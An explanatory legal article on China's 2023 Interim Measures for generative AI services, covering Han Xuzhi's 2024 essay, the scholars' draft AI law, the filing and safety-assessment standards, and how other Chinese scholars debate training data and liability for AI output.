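# Han Xuzhi on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

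## What do the Interim Measures require of a company that offers generative AI?

Han Xuzhi (韩旭至) is a Chinese legal scholar who in 2024 was an associate professor at East China University of Political Science and Law and one of the drafters of a scholars' proposal for a national AI law. A legal scholar's reading of China's generative AI rules matters because companies have to interpret the rules to work out their obligations. The rules have only 24 short articles, leave several central terms undefined, and refer to other laws for much of the rest.

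The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the legal researchers Sun and Zeng describe them as China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

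### Whom the rules bind, and to what

Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A bank that gives its analysts a drafting tool is therefore exempt, but the Measures apply once its customers can use the tool too. Article 22 also counts as a "provider" anyone who offers generation through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. It is less clear how this applies to a developer that sells only to businesses, though Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports such supply between companies. Article 20 has the CAC notify other bodies to take "technical measures" against services run from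 abroad, which in practice means blocking them.

Article 4 sets the content rules, which apply to both providing and using generative AI services. In the official Chinese text, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the first rule is to uphold the "core socialist values" and not generate what other laws already prohibit: incitement to subvert the state or split the country, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, and false and harmful information. The other rules are closer to what a European or American lawyer would expect. Providers must work against discrimination at every stage from algorithm design to service. They must respect intellectual property and trade secrets, and must not infringe anyone's reputation, likeness or privacy. They must also take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output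 more accurate.

Article 7 governs training data. According to the English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, and their training must not infringe intellectual property rights. They need the person's consent or another legal basis to use personal information, and they must take effective measures to improve the data's quality, meaning its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Because the article covers foundation models, the many firms that build on someone else's model must also consider where that model came from. If people label data by hand, Article 8 also requires written labelling rules, spot checks and training for the labellers.

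The first sentence of Article 9 is probably the most demanding. It makes a provider responsible as a producer of online information content. Sun and Zeng trace the term to CAC provisions of 2019, which set separate duties for content producers, platforms and users. A chatbot company is therefore classed with those who write and publish, even though each answer responds to a user's prompt. Scholars dispute how well the category fits. The provider must also sign a service agreement with registered users. Sun and Zeng read this as letting the two sides divide some of the risk by contract, though not letting the provider transfer its own responsibility to the user.

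Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it, then correct the fault by retraining the model or similar means, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the activity as well.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Article 21 directs the authorities to punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes. If none of these laws provides a penalty, the authorities can use the Measures' own sanctions, which are a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the violation. If the provider refuses or the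 case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC had published a stricter version for comment on 11 April 2023. Set beside the translation in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), the final text differs most on these points:

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
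|---|---|---|
| Scope | Names research and development alongside use; no exemption (Art. 2) | Services to the public; research and internal use exempt (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it (Art. 7) | Effective measures to increase it (Art. 7) |
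| Illegal output | Filtering, and retraining within three months (Art. 15) | Stop, remove, correct and report; no deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment | All services to the public, before launch (Art. 6) | Only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Sanctions where other laws are silent | Up to termination, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Up to suspension; no fine (Art. 21) |

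The second and third rows show the most important change. No developer can guarantee that a language model's output is always true, or that all the text in a corpus taken from the internet is accurate, so under the April wording every provider would have been in breach from its first day. Sun and Zeng describe this as a change from duties of outcome to duties of conduct. A regulator now has to decide whether the company did enough, a standard that is easier to meet but less precise.

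Other changes are smaller than they look. In Chinese, the draft's sentence on scope already tied research and development to serving the public, so the exemption partly spells out what a careful reader could have argued before. Article 14 drops the three-month deadline but still includes retraining, so Sun and Zeng go too far when they write that providers no longer have to prevent illegal content from being generated again within three months and that the article "merely" requires them to stop and remove it. The article also adds a duty to report to the authorities that was not in the corresponding draft provisions. The Measures set no fines of their own, but a provider that mishandles personal data can still be fined under the Personal Information Protection Law.

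The final Measures dropped two of the draft's rules about users, the requirement that they give their real identity and the ban on profiling them from what they type. Sun and Zeng think industry and legal experts brought about several of the revisions, and name Baidu and SenseTime among the companies consulted.

### Two filings and a test

A company that falls under Article 17 meets two procedures with confusingly similar names.

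The algorithm filing requirement comes from the CAC's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of starting its service, a provider must use an online system to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the regulator has thirty working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The provider must then display the number on its website or app. It must also update the filing within ten working days of any change to the filed information, and cancel it within twenty working days of closing the service.

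Generative AI service filing is a different matter, and the Measures nowhere set it out. Article 17 mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing; the separate filing of the service grew up in practice. The CAC nonetheless treats the Measures as its basis in its latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The company settles which route applies. A service with a model of its own needs a filing. An app that directly calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a registration with the local CAC office.
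2. It assesses the safety of its data, its model and its service.
3. It applies through the CAC office for its area. A filing is complete only at the national CAC, which publishes the list.
4. Once online, it shows the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product page.

Filing works more like a licence than a notification. According to Sun and Zeng, when eleven companies had completed their filings by early September 2023, the press reported that they had "received approval" to open to the public. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026, the CAC counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps. The 497 new filings in those ten months exceeded the 446 in all of 2025.

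For the assessment, companies now work from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025 and available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. It sorts the dangers into 31 types, from incitement to subvert the state, through nine kinds of discrimination, to answers that are simply unhelpful in a field such as medicine. The company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus two further banks of at least 500 each: questions the model must refuse, and questions it must not refuse. The main pass marks are these:

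| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items per type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each | At least 90% acceptable |
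| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row requires the bank of questions that a model should answer to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs. Without this requirement, a model could do well on the row above by refusing every question that touches on politics. A company therefore has to have its model discuss these subjects in a way the assessor will accept.

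The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how enforceable its stricter parts are, given how hard Chinese firms compete and how often they replace their models. But the standard's introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports, so a firm that wants a filing number has little reason to ignore it.

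### A chatbot, from its data to its first complaint

Suppose a firm in Hangzhou wants to launch a general chatbot on a model it trains itself. Its training text comes from web pages, books bought from a data dealer, and old conversations from its customer-service line.

The standard sets different requirements for each source. The firm must sample every website before collecting from it and exclude any where more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It must also keep collection records and not collect pages whose owners have barred crawlers. For the books, it needs a valid contract and the dealer's commitments on source, quality and safety, with supporting material. If the dealer cannot supply these, the firm cannot use the corpus. For the old conversations, it needs records showing that the customers authorised this use, and consent or another legal basis for any personal information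 in them. After filtering, someone must check at least 4,000 pieces of text by hand, and no more than 160 of the 4,000 may fail.

Then people label examples to train the model. No one may review their own labels, and a reviewer must approve every safety label. When the model is ready, the company asks it 1,000 test questions, and no more than 100 answers may show any of the 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 it should answer.

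The firm submits these results to the CAC's local office, also makes its algorithm filing, and waits. A company that wants to launch sooner could skip much of this by calling a model already on the list and registering its app.

On launch day, the chatbot displays its model name and filing number. The firm has published the service's intended users and purpose, as Article 10 requires, and has taken steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on it. Users sign a service agreement. If the firm wants to train on what users type, it must let them turn this off. If that option is in a menu, it must be no more than four clicks from the main screen. The firm also provides a complaints page that states a time limit for handling complaints.

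In the second week, a shopkeeper uses that page to complain because the chatbot has been falsely telling people that he went to prison for fraud. Article 15 requires the firm to handle the complaint promptly and tell him the outcome, and Article 11 lets him ask it to correct or delete his personal information. The firm cannot blame a user's question for the claim, because Article 9 makes the firm responsible as the content's producer. Article 14 less clearly applies, because the Measures do not define "illegal content". Sun and Zeng think the term most likely means the content that Article 4 bans by reference to other laws. That content includes false and harmful information, so a cautious firm would immediately block the claim, retrain the model to keep it from recurring, and report the case.

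If the firm does nothing, the shopkeeper can complain to the authorities under Article 18, provided he uses the service himself. Inspectors may then ask where the training data came from, how much there was and what the labelling rules say, and Article 19 obliges the firm to explain. If the firm refuses to correct the fault, the authorities can suspend its service. The Measures have no rule on compensation, so the shopkeeper would have to sue for it under general civil law.

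### Rules added since 2023

Article 12 requires providers to label generated images, video and similar content, but leaves the details to an earlier regulation on deep synthesis. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, now supplies many of those details. Published as 国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会's *人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), it has been in force since 1 September 2025. It provides for explicit labels, which a user can see or hear, and implicit ones, which are stored in the file's data.

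The larger addition is a separate set of interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and require age checks and a safety assessment both before launch and when a service reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that customer service, question answering, work assistants and study tools are not covered as long as they involve no sustained emotional interaction. The Hangzhou chatbot would therefore not be covered unless the firm gave it a personality and encouraged users to confide in it.

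That boundary is hard to find in practice. The large companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qwen both announced that they would close user-built agents on the day the rules took effect, according to 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University whom they interviewed, attributed the closures to the cost of compliance and the vagueness of "sustained emotional interaction".

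In spring 2026, trial measures on ethics review took effect for companies, universities and hospitals that work on AI. Three high-risk kinds of project, including models that can steer public consciousness, need a second review by outside experts. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) notes that a project can skip this second review if it has already completed a filing under the generative AI or algorithm rules and that filing included an ethics review. The CAC is also revising the broader regulation on internet information services, and reopened consultation on the draft in July 2026. 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft has a new section on AI services, which covers labelling and the handling of serious safety risks, among other things. The revised regulation would apply alongside the Interim Measures without amending them.

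The Measures appear not to have been amended since the agencies issued them in 2023. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 still cites them under their original title, including the word "interim". Their effect can still change, because Article 21 takes its penalties from other statutes. One of these is the Cybersecurity Law, and the July consultation notice, 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), refers to an amended version of it.

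## What has Han Xuzhi put on record about the Measures?

Han has two texts from the spring of 2024 that bear on the Measures, a short essay signed alone and a draft AI law written with six other people. Neither is a commentary on the Measures. The essay mentions them once and does not discuss content producer responsibility, training data or filing, so it does not show what Han thinks of those rules.

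The essay appeared in May 2024 as part of Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium on a future AI law in Beihang University's social sciences journal. The contributors signed their sections separately. Han's entry also lists Han as deputy head of the Digital Rule of Law Institute at Han's own university, in addition to the associate professorship. The Measures had been in force for about nine months by then, so Han was writing about the final text, not the April 2023 draft.

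### A law for products as well as services

Han discusses whose conduct an AI law should cover. Han argues that because the law's purpose is to promote AI and guard against its risks, it has to cover AI from its source to its end user, and so should bind developers and users as well as providers. Han contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which applies once someone places a system on the market or puts it into service. Han argues that this condition makes sense for product liability but not for regulation, and that China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information already cover the whole process. Han would also cover conduct abroad that may affect China's security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations.

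Han next defines AI. If AI meant any use of computers to simulate human intelligence, Han writes, many ordinary automated systems would fall under the law. Han's definition therefore adds a purpose (specialised or general) and a use (such as predicting, recommending, deciding or generating content). These additions probably don't exclude much, since a twenty-year-old program that recommends whether to grant a loan arguably meets every part of the definition.

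Han then argues that law can govern only what people do, not a technology as such, so an AI law should regulate the development, provision and use of AI products and services. Han's examples of AI products are self-driving cars and surgical robots. The Measures, like the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, focus on services. Han attributes this to the limits of the CAC's remit and sees no reason for a national law to share that focus.

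Han is right about the wording, since Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate content for the public. Han's explanation for the wording is harder to check. According to the order published with the Measures, a CAC meeting adopted them on 23 May 2023 and the six other agencies agreed to them. That fits Han's account of a text shaped by one regulator's powers. But the April draft, which the CAC published on its own, referred to generative AI "products or services". The CAC may have thought in April that it could regulate products, or it may have dropped them because it found that it could not. Han cites no evidence that would show which explanation is correct.

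The examples do not help much either. The Measures would not cover a surgical robot even if Article 2 mentioned products, because the robot does not generate text, images or similar content for the public. A talking toy that runs a language model on its own chip would be a better test, because its maker sells an object and may never have contact with the child who uses it, so it is unclear whether the maker is offering a service.

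The Measures also cover more than the offering of a service. Article 7 regulates how a provider trains its model, and Article 4 applies to people who use a service as well as those who offer it. But the Measures place no duty on developers who never serve the public themselves. Han's proposal would fill this gap, and Han does not ask for any article of the Measures to be rewritten.

### Four exemptions

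Having drawn the scope widely, Han proposes four exemptions.

The first exemption is for pure scientific research. Without it, Han writes, many university laboratories would have to meet duties on risk assessment and data quality. Development would fall under the law if the resulting product or service goes to a third party or the public. This resembles the Measures' own exemption for research and internal use, but Han would regulate more companies. Han's test would cover a developer that sells its model only to other businesses, because the customer is a third party, while the developer's position under the Measures is unclear. The bank with the in-house drafting tool is exempt under the Measures but would be a regulated user under Han's proposal, because the proposal's exemption for users covers only individuals in their private lives.

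The second exemption is for providing open-source AI free of charge. Han argues that developers can hardly control what others do with an open model, and that extra duties would damage the open-source community the industry depends on. The Measures have no such exemption. Han's argument is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for every later use of a model, but a weaker one for excusing them from testing it before release, which they can still control.

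Third, Han points out that people now train large models at home for their own needs. Han thinks an AI law should concentrate on relationships in which one side has much greater digital capability, and that the Civil Code can deal with the rest. The Measures make no such distinction for users, so someone who asks a chatbot for a forbidden text at home is still subject to Article 4.

The last exemption is for military AI, which cannot report to civilian regulators in the ordinary way and, in Han's view, needs separate rules.

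### The scholars' draft AI law

Most of these proposals had already appeared in the draft law, which the WeChat account of Han's institute published on 16 March 2024. Global Times reported its presentation in Beijing. The seven drafters listed in the English translation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, are:

- Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law
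- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

The draft has 96 articles and no legal force. It does not attribute clauses to individual drafters, so Han's name on it shows what Han was willing to support publicly, not what Han proposed. The May essay gives a little evidence of what Han proposed. It does not cite the draft, but its arguments match Articles 2 (scope), 19 (open source), 90 (the exception for open-source models), 94 (definitions) and 95 (exemptions).

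Han's own wording on open-source AI is more careful than the draft's. Han would exempt the act of providing it for free, while Article 95 of the draft exempts "free and open-source AI" altogether. Read literally, Article 95 would exempt a company that uses such a model to screen job applicants. It would also exempt the developer of a very powerful model from the draft's strictest duties, as long as the developer gave the model away. The article is also hard to reconcile with Article 90, which makes whoever builds on a foundation model liable for what they build.

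The main differences from the Measures are these:

| Subject | Interim Measures | Scholars' draft AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Provider is responsible as content producer; must stop, remove, correct and report (Arts. 9, 14) | Provider must take preventive measures, and stop, remove and report (Art. 47) |
| Copyright in training data | Training must not infringe intellectual property (Art. 7) | Training without permission or payment allowed on certain conditions (Art. 24) |
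| Risk assessment | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) | All products and services before launch; "critical AI" at least once a year (Arts. 42, 54) |
| Registration | Algorithm filing for the same services (Art. 17) | Critical AI, plus whatever other laws and regulations require (Art. 53) |
| Compensation | No rule | Provider liable if it breached its duties; for critical AI, it must prove it was not at fault (Art. 85) |
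| Largest fine | None of their own (Art. 21) | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Art. 82) |

Much of the draft comes directly from the Measures. Article 45 repeats the duty to take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, but places it on developers. Article 46 keeps the duties to state whom a service is for and to act against users who break the law. Article 49, on licences and foreign investment, closely follows Article 23 of the Measures.

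### Training data and content

The copyright rule is a real change. Under Article 24, a developer could train on other people's works without asking or paying, provided that the use differs from the work's original purpose or function, does not affect its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The developer would also have to mark the source conspicuously. The firm in Hangzhou might then not need a copyright licence for the books it wants to train on. But authors and developers disagree about the main question, whether training harms the owner's interests, so the courts would still have to decide it. The drafters also don't specify where a developer should put the mark when its corpus consists of millions of web pages.

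The drafters revived a limit on profiling that the CAC had dropped after April 2023. Article 34 of the scholars' draft would bar developers and providers from using AI to analyse a person's habits, interests, finances or health without that person's consent or another legal ground.

The draft's content rules look quite different from those in the Measures but would probably have a similar effect. The draft does not repeat Article 4's call to uphold the core socialist values or its list of forbidden subjects. Its Article 47 refers instead to false and harmful information and other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Since other laws would remain in force, a chatbot would gain little freedom to discuss politics. Article 47 would require providers to take steps in advance to prevent such content but, unlike Article 14 of the Measures, would not expressly require them to retrain the model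 afterwards.

### From filing to "critical AI"

Article 3 of the Measures provides for classified and graded regulation but sets out no classes or grades. The scholars' draft has a category called critical AI for systems that need closer supervision. It covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Other laws and administrative regulations could add to this category.

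The developers and providers of critical AI would need a dedicated safety body, a named person in charge and an emergency plan. They would have to assess their systems at least once a year and report the results. Other developers and providers would assess the risks before launch, or pay someone else to do it, and keep the report for at least three years. They would not have to submit it for approval, so an ordinary chatbot could go online without the long wait that the generative AI service filing now involves.

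Article 53 keeps any registration that "laws and regulations" require, but the drafters do not say whether the generative AI service filing would survive. In strict Chinese usage, the phrase excludes rules issued by ministries and agencies, such as the Measures. However, a regulator that wanted to keep its filing system could ask the State Council for a regulation to support it.

The category is also vague. The draft gives no figure for the size of a critical foundation model, and many services could affect someone's dignity. Another group of scholars, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, avoided grading for this reason in its proposal, the Model AI Law 2.0. Zhou Hui, who wrote about that proposal in the 2024 symposium, explains that unclear grades would make it harder for companies to plan and raise their costs. Zhou's group preferred a list of activities that need a licence. Providers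 outside the list would only have to file, and only once they had enough users. Article 62 of the draft from Han's group partly addresses this objection. The state identifies critical AI and announces the results, and a provider has seven working days to register after it receives notice. A company would not have to guess its status, but it still could not predict it when deciding what to build.

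### Who pays for a false answer?

The draft differs most from the Measures on liability. It has no equivalent of content producer responsibility. In most cases, a provider would have to compensate an injured person only if it had failed to fulfil its duties under the law. Article 87 adds a safe harbour like the one for online platforms. If a user uses an AI service to wrong someone, the injured person can notify the provider, which must pass the notice on and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. A provider that does not act in time shares liability for the additional damage. A provider is also liable together with the user if it knew, or should have known, about the wrong and did nothing.

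Cheng Ying, another drafter, gives a reason for such a rule in the symposium. Cheng writes that current rules tend to make service providers liable even though they have little control, and that this discourages innovation. Han's essay addresses the question only in the exemption for open-source models.

Under the Measures, the firm behind the Hangzhou chatbot is responsible, as producer, for the false statement that the shopkeeper was a convicted fraudster. Under the scholars' draft, the safe harbour would hardly fit his case, because a user who innocently asks about a shop has not wronged anyone. He would have to rely on Article 85 and show that the firm had breached a duty, for instance by taking no measures against false information. If the firm had taken reasonable measures and the model had still generated the false statement, he might get nothing. He would be better off if the chatbot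 counted as critical AI, since the firm would then have to prove that it was not at fault.

The draft would help him somewhat on procedure. The Measures let users complain to the authorities, but Article 40 of the draft would let him sue if the firm refused or ignored his request to correct the information. Article 89 would allow punitive damages in serious cases where a company knew of a significant safety risk and did not act.

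The draft's public penalties would be much heavier than those under the Measures. Besides fining companies, the authorities could fine managers and others directly responsible up to 1 million yuan in serious cases. Under Article 93, they could reduce or waive the administrative penalty for a company that has an effective compliance system, cooperates, corrects the violation and accepts punishment. A similar rule would apply to criminal penalties.

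### China still has no AI law

In June 2023 the State Council's annual legislative plan included an AI law among the drafts the council was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Zheng Zhifeng, another of Han's co-drafters, cited the plan in the 2024 symposium and thought a comprehensive law was close.

It has taken longer than that. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes China's approach as one of "small incisions", in which regulators add rules for particular technologies and risks in place of a single AI law. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, reports that by June 2026 China had committed to more research on AI legislation and planned to move drafting forward. The essay still treats the basic approach as an open question and warns that a law organised around a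 list of risks could stop matching what the technology can do.

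## How do other scholars read the same provisions?

As long as China has no AI law, scholars who want to change how it regulates generative AI have to start from the Measures. They disagree about whether the rules suit large models, whether developers can meet the duties on training data, whether a provider should be responsible for output as if it had written it, and whether the Measures are strict or lenient overall.

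### Rules for services in an industry built on models

Qin Ruibiao of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics argues in *Generative AI Governance in the Era of Large Models* (2024) that the Measures suit an earlier kind of AI. A large model can do many tasks, including some that emerge only as models grow, and companies now train one model and build many applications on it or rent it out. According to Qin, the Measures still rely on three older ideas: grading services by risk, making the platform responsible, and requiring transparent algorithms. Qin objects that the risk of a model with so many possible uses is hard to grade, that making the platform responsible leaves out other companies in the chain, and that no one can fully explain how a large model arrives at an answer. Qin would keep the existing framework but add separate rules for each layer of the industry, adjust the rules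 more quickly, give duties to more of the companies involved, and use ethics rules where transparency falls short.

Zhang Linghan (2023) had made a similar case in *The Legal Positioning and Hierarchical Governance of Generative AI* in the month the final Measures came out. Zhang Linghan, who later drafted the scholars' AI law with Han and others, starts from the categories in existing Chinese rules (technical supporters, service providers and content producers) and finds that none of them fits the industry's layers of general base models, specialised models and applications.

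Suppose a hospital's website has a chatbot that runs on a medical model, which one company adapted from another company's general model. Zhang Linghan would treat the general model as infrastructure, with rules meant mainly to help it develop. The company that adapted it would have duties that depend on the level of risk, and a safe harbour from liability. Regulators would adapt their rules for the hospital's chatbot quickly and tolerate reasonable errors.

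The Measures take some account of models. The CAC's rules on deep synthesis, adopted in November 2022, dealt with what algorithms generate but hardly with how companies train them. Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, think this gap is why China needed a separate regulation so soon afterwards. Filing practice has also moved towards a layered approach, since the hospital would need only a registration if it directly called a medical model already on the CAC's list. But Qin and Zhang Linghan have a strong case on responsibility, because the Measures do not divide it between the hospital and the company behind the model. Article 9 makes the hospital responsible for a wrong answer as its producer, and the company may be responsible too, because Article 22 counts suppliers of an API as providers.

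Kang Xiao (2024), in *How should Administrative Law Respond to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also sees control over algorithms as spread among several parties and wants rules based on the relations between them. Kang would add a duty to explain algorithms to users and a new kind of security assessment. Kang mainly objects that the Measures rank too low in the legal order to solve these problems, because the agencies that issued them cannot rewrite a statute.

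Calls for "agile" regulation are hard to turn into rules. In *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, Luo Zhimin and Hong Yifan (2026) support one concrete form of it, the sandbox, in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision.

Han agrees with Qin that the law should reach more than the company that provides the service, but does not rely on dividing models into layers. In a later article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang Linghan makes promoting development the goal of an AI law, whereas Han names both promoting development and guarding against risk.

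### Can developers meet the duties on training data?

Xu Ke, of the University of International Business and Economics, objected to the duties in Article 7 at a seminar on the April draft, saying that developers can hardly ensure that all their pre-training data is legal. Abiri and Huang report that Xu Ke also said there is no direct link between a piece of training data and a given output. The final text still requires lawful sources, so the objection still applies.

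*Legal Risks and Governance Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, recommends permitting a wider range of uses of copyrighted works and personal data that are already public, so that more data can lawfully be used for training. It points out that a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its training data.

The difficulty with personal data is partly technical. *The Challenge of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Personal Information Protection and Its Risk Regulation* (2024) argues that a developer cannot properly obtain informed consent for processing inside a black box. The Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to process already public information within a "reasonable scope", but the article says it is doubtful that generative AI can stay within that scope, whether one judges it by the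 information's original purpose or by the setting in which it appeared. It proposes adapting the rules on consent and on public information.

Xu Wei, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, is less worried. *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu's study of the damages providers should pay for infringing output, argues that a model may generally output personal information that someone has lawfully made public, unless the information is sensitive or the person has ruled out its use for AI. This concerns output, not training, but the same test of reasonable scope applies to both. Xu also rejects the idea that AI's unpredictability excuses unlawful training, because a provider knowingly chooses its data and can control the choice. That is fair when a developer knows what a source contains, as when it buys a collection of pirated books, but a developer that samples a million websites,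 as the national standard allows, still won't know what is on each page.

The case against a wider exception is that it would harm authors. *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* (2025), a preprint on the Measures, warns that treating the collection of works for training as fair use would infringe authors' rights and hurt their livelihoods. Licences would avoid this, but Xu Wei notes that no market price for them exists yet. The New York Times and OpenAI failed to agree on one and ended up in court.

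Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权“双阶”避风港规则的构建*, propose a compromise. A developer could train on works without asking first if it disclosed information about its use of them, respected any owner who had reserved their rights, gained no direct economic benefit from the works, and paid compensation on a collective basis. A developer that met these conditions would not have to make the model unlearn anything. At the output stage it would have other duties, such as filtering out works on request and removing duplicate works from the data, which makes a model less likely to reproduce them. The condition on direct economic benefit could exclude a lot of training, since a company that sells chatbot subscriptions arguably profits from everything the model learned. The scholars' draft AI law that Han signed is more generous to developers, because it would allow training without payment.

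Kang instead proposes combining better access to public data with a filing system for training data and a mechanism for establishing trust that the data is lawful. Filing would give the regulator a record before a dispute begins, whereas Article 19 only obliges a provider to explain its data when inspectors ask. But filing would not legalize any use of a book that is now unlawful, so the exception matters more to a developer worried about copyright. Only the legislature or the courts can settle the exception's limits, which illustrates Kang's point about the low rank of the Measures.

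Han's only documented position on training data is the signature on the draft law.

### Is a chatbot company the author of its answers?

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online information content. According to the 2025 preprint, this greatly increases providers' liability, and the proposal drew criticism during the public consultation. Abiri and Huang see some relief in the final text, which replaces the draft's term, content producer, with the longer one from the CAC's 2019 provisions and so gives officials less room to invent new duties.

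Much of the later debate concerns private lawsuits, where scholars often classify the provider differently. Xiong Qi of Huazhong University of Science and Technology complains in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025) that China's governing texts do not distinguish providing content from providing a service, which leaves courts unsure which law to apply. Xiong concludes that in copyright cases a generative AI platform is still a network service provider, and that courts should treat it by analogy with a company that stores its users' files. If a particular prompt reliably produces an infringing image, the platform may have to change the model's parameters.

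Yang Xianbin (2024), who works at Han's university, argues in *The Assumption and Limitation of Indirect Infringement Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Provider* that the provider is both a content producer and a platform manager. In Yang's view, a provider that neglects its duty to review content should normally pay only a supplementary share, which it could recover from the wrongdoer. A provider that knew or should have known of the harm would be jointly liable and might owe punitive damages.

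These positions are compatible with Article 9 if the article defines only a provider's duties to the regulator. The CAC could then treat a company as a content producer while a civil court treats it as an intermediary. The Measures do not explicitly provide for this, but they do not exclude it either, because they contain no rule on compensation.

### What the injured person gets

The scholars' views on fault vary even more than their labels. Xu Wei's 2025 article lists the main positions. Wang Liming, a civil lawyer who helped draft the Civil Code, would make a provider liable only if the victim proves fault. The Model AI Law 2.0 would presume fault and let the provider disprove it. The draft that Han signed combines the two rules. Xu Wei himself had earlier argued for liability without fault. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal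 Information*, would presume fault only when the defendant is a processor of personal information.

Zhu's rule would help the shopkeeper whom the Hangzhou chatbot falsely described as a convicted fraudster. Article 9 also holds a provider responsible as a processor when personal information is involved, so the firm would probably have to prove it was not at fault.

Xu Wei thinks a false statement about someone by a generative AI service should count as initial evidence that the person's reputation has suffered. The provider would then have to show otherwise, perhaps by pointing to a clear warning that its answers may be wrong. But Xu Wei thinks damages should generally be low and compensation for mental distress rare, because providers rarely intend harm and each conversation reaches one user. In a 2024 copyright case over generated pictures of the superhero Ultraman, the Guangzhou Internet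 Court awarded 10,000 yuan, including costs. When Xu Wei wrote, no Chinese court had decided a case in which generative AI output had infringed someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights.

The shopkeeper would get a correction. Xu Wei says the best remedy is for the firm to send it to every user who received the false claim, or to publish it on a dedicated page if the firm cannot identify them. An apology would usually be unnecessary.

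In an earlier article, *On the Application of Notification Rule in the Scenario of Generative AI Infringement* (2024), Xu Wei argues that the Civil Code's notice rule for online platforms applies directly to generative AI. In Xu's view, a screenshot of the conversation is enough to support a complaint. Deleting the old answer achieves little, so the provider's main duty is to keep the model from generating the claim again, for a limited time and as far as the technology and business model allow.

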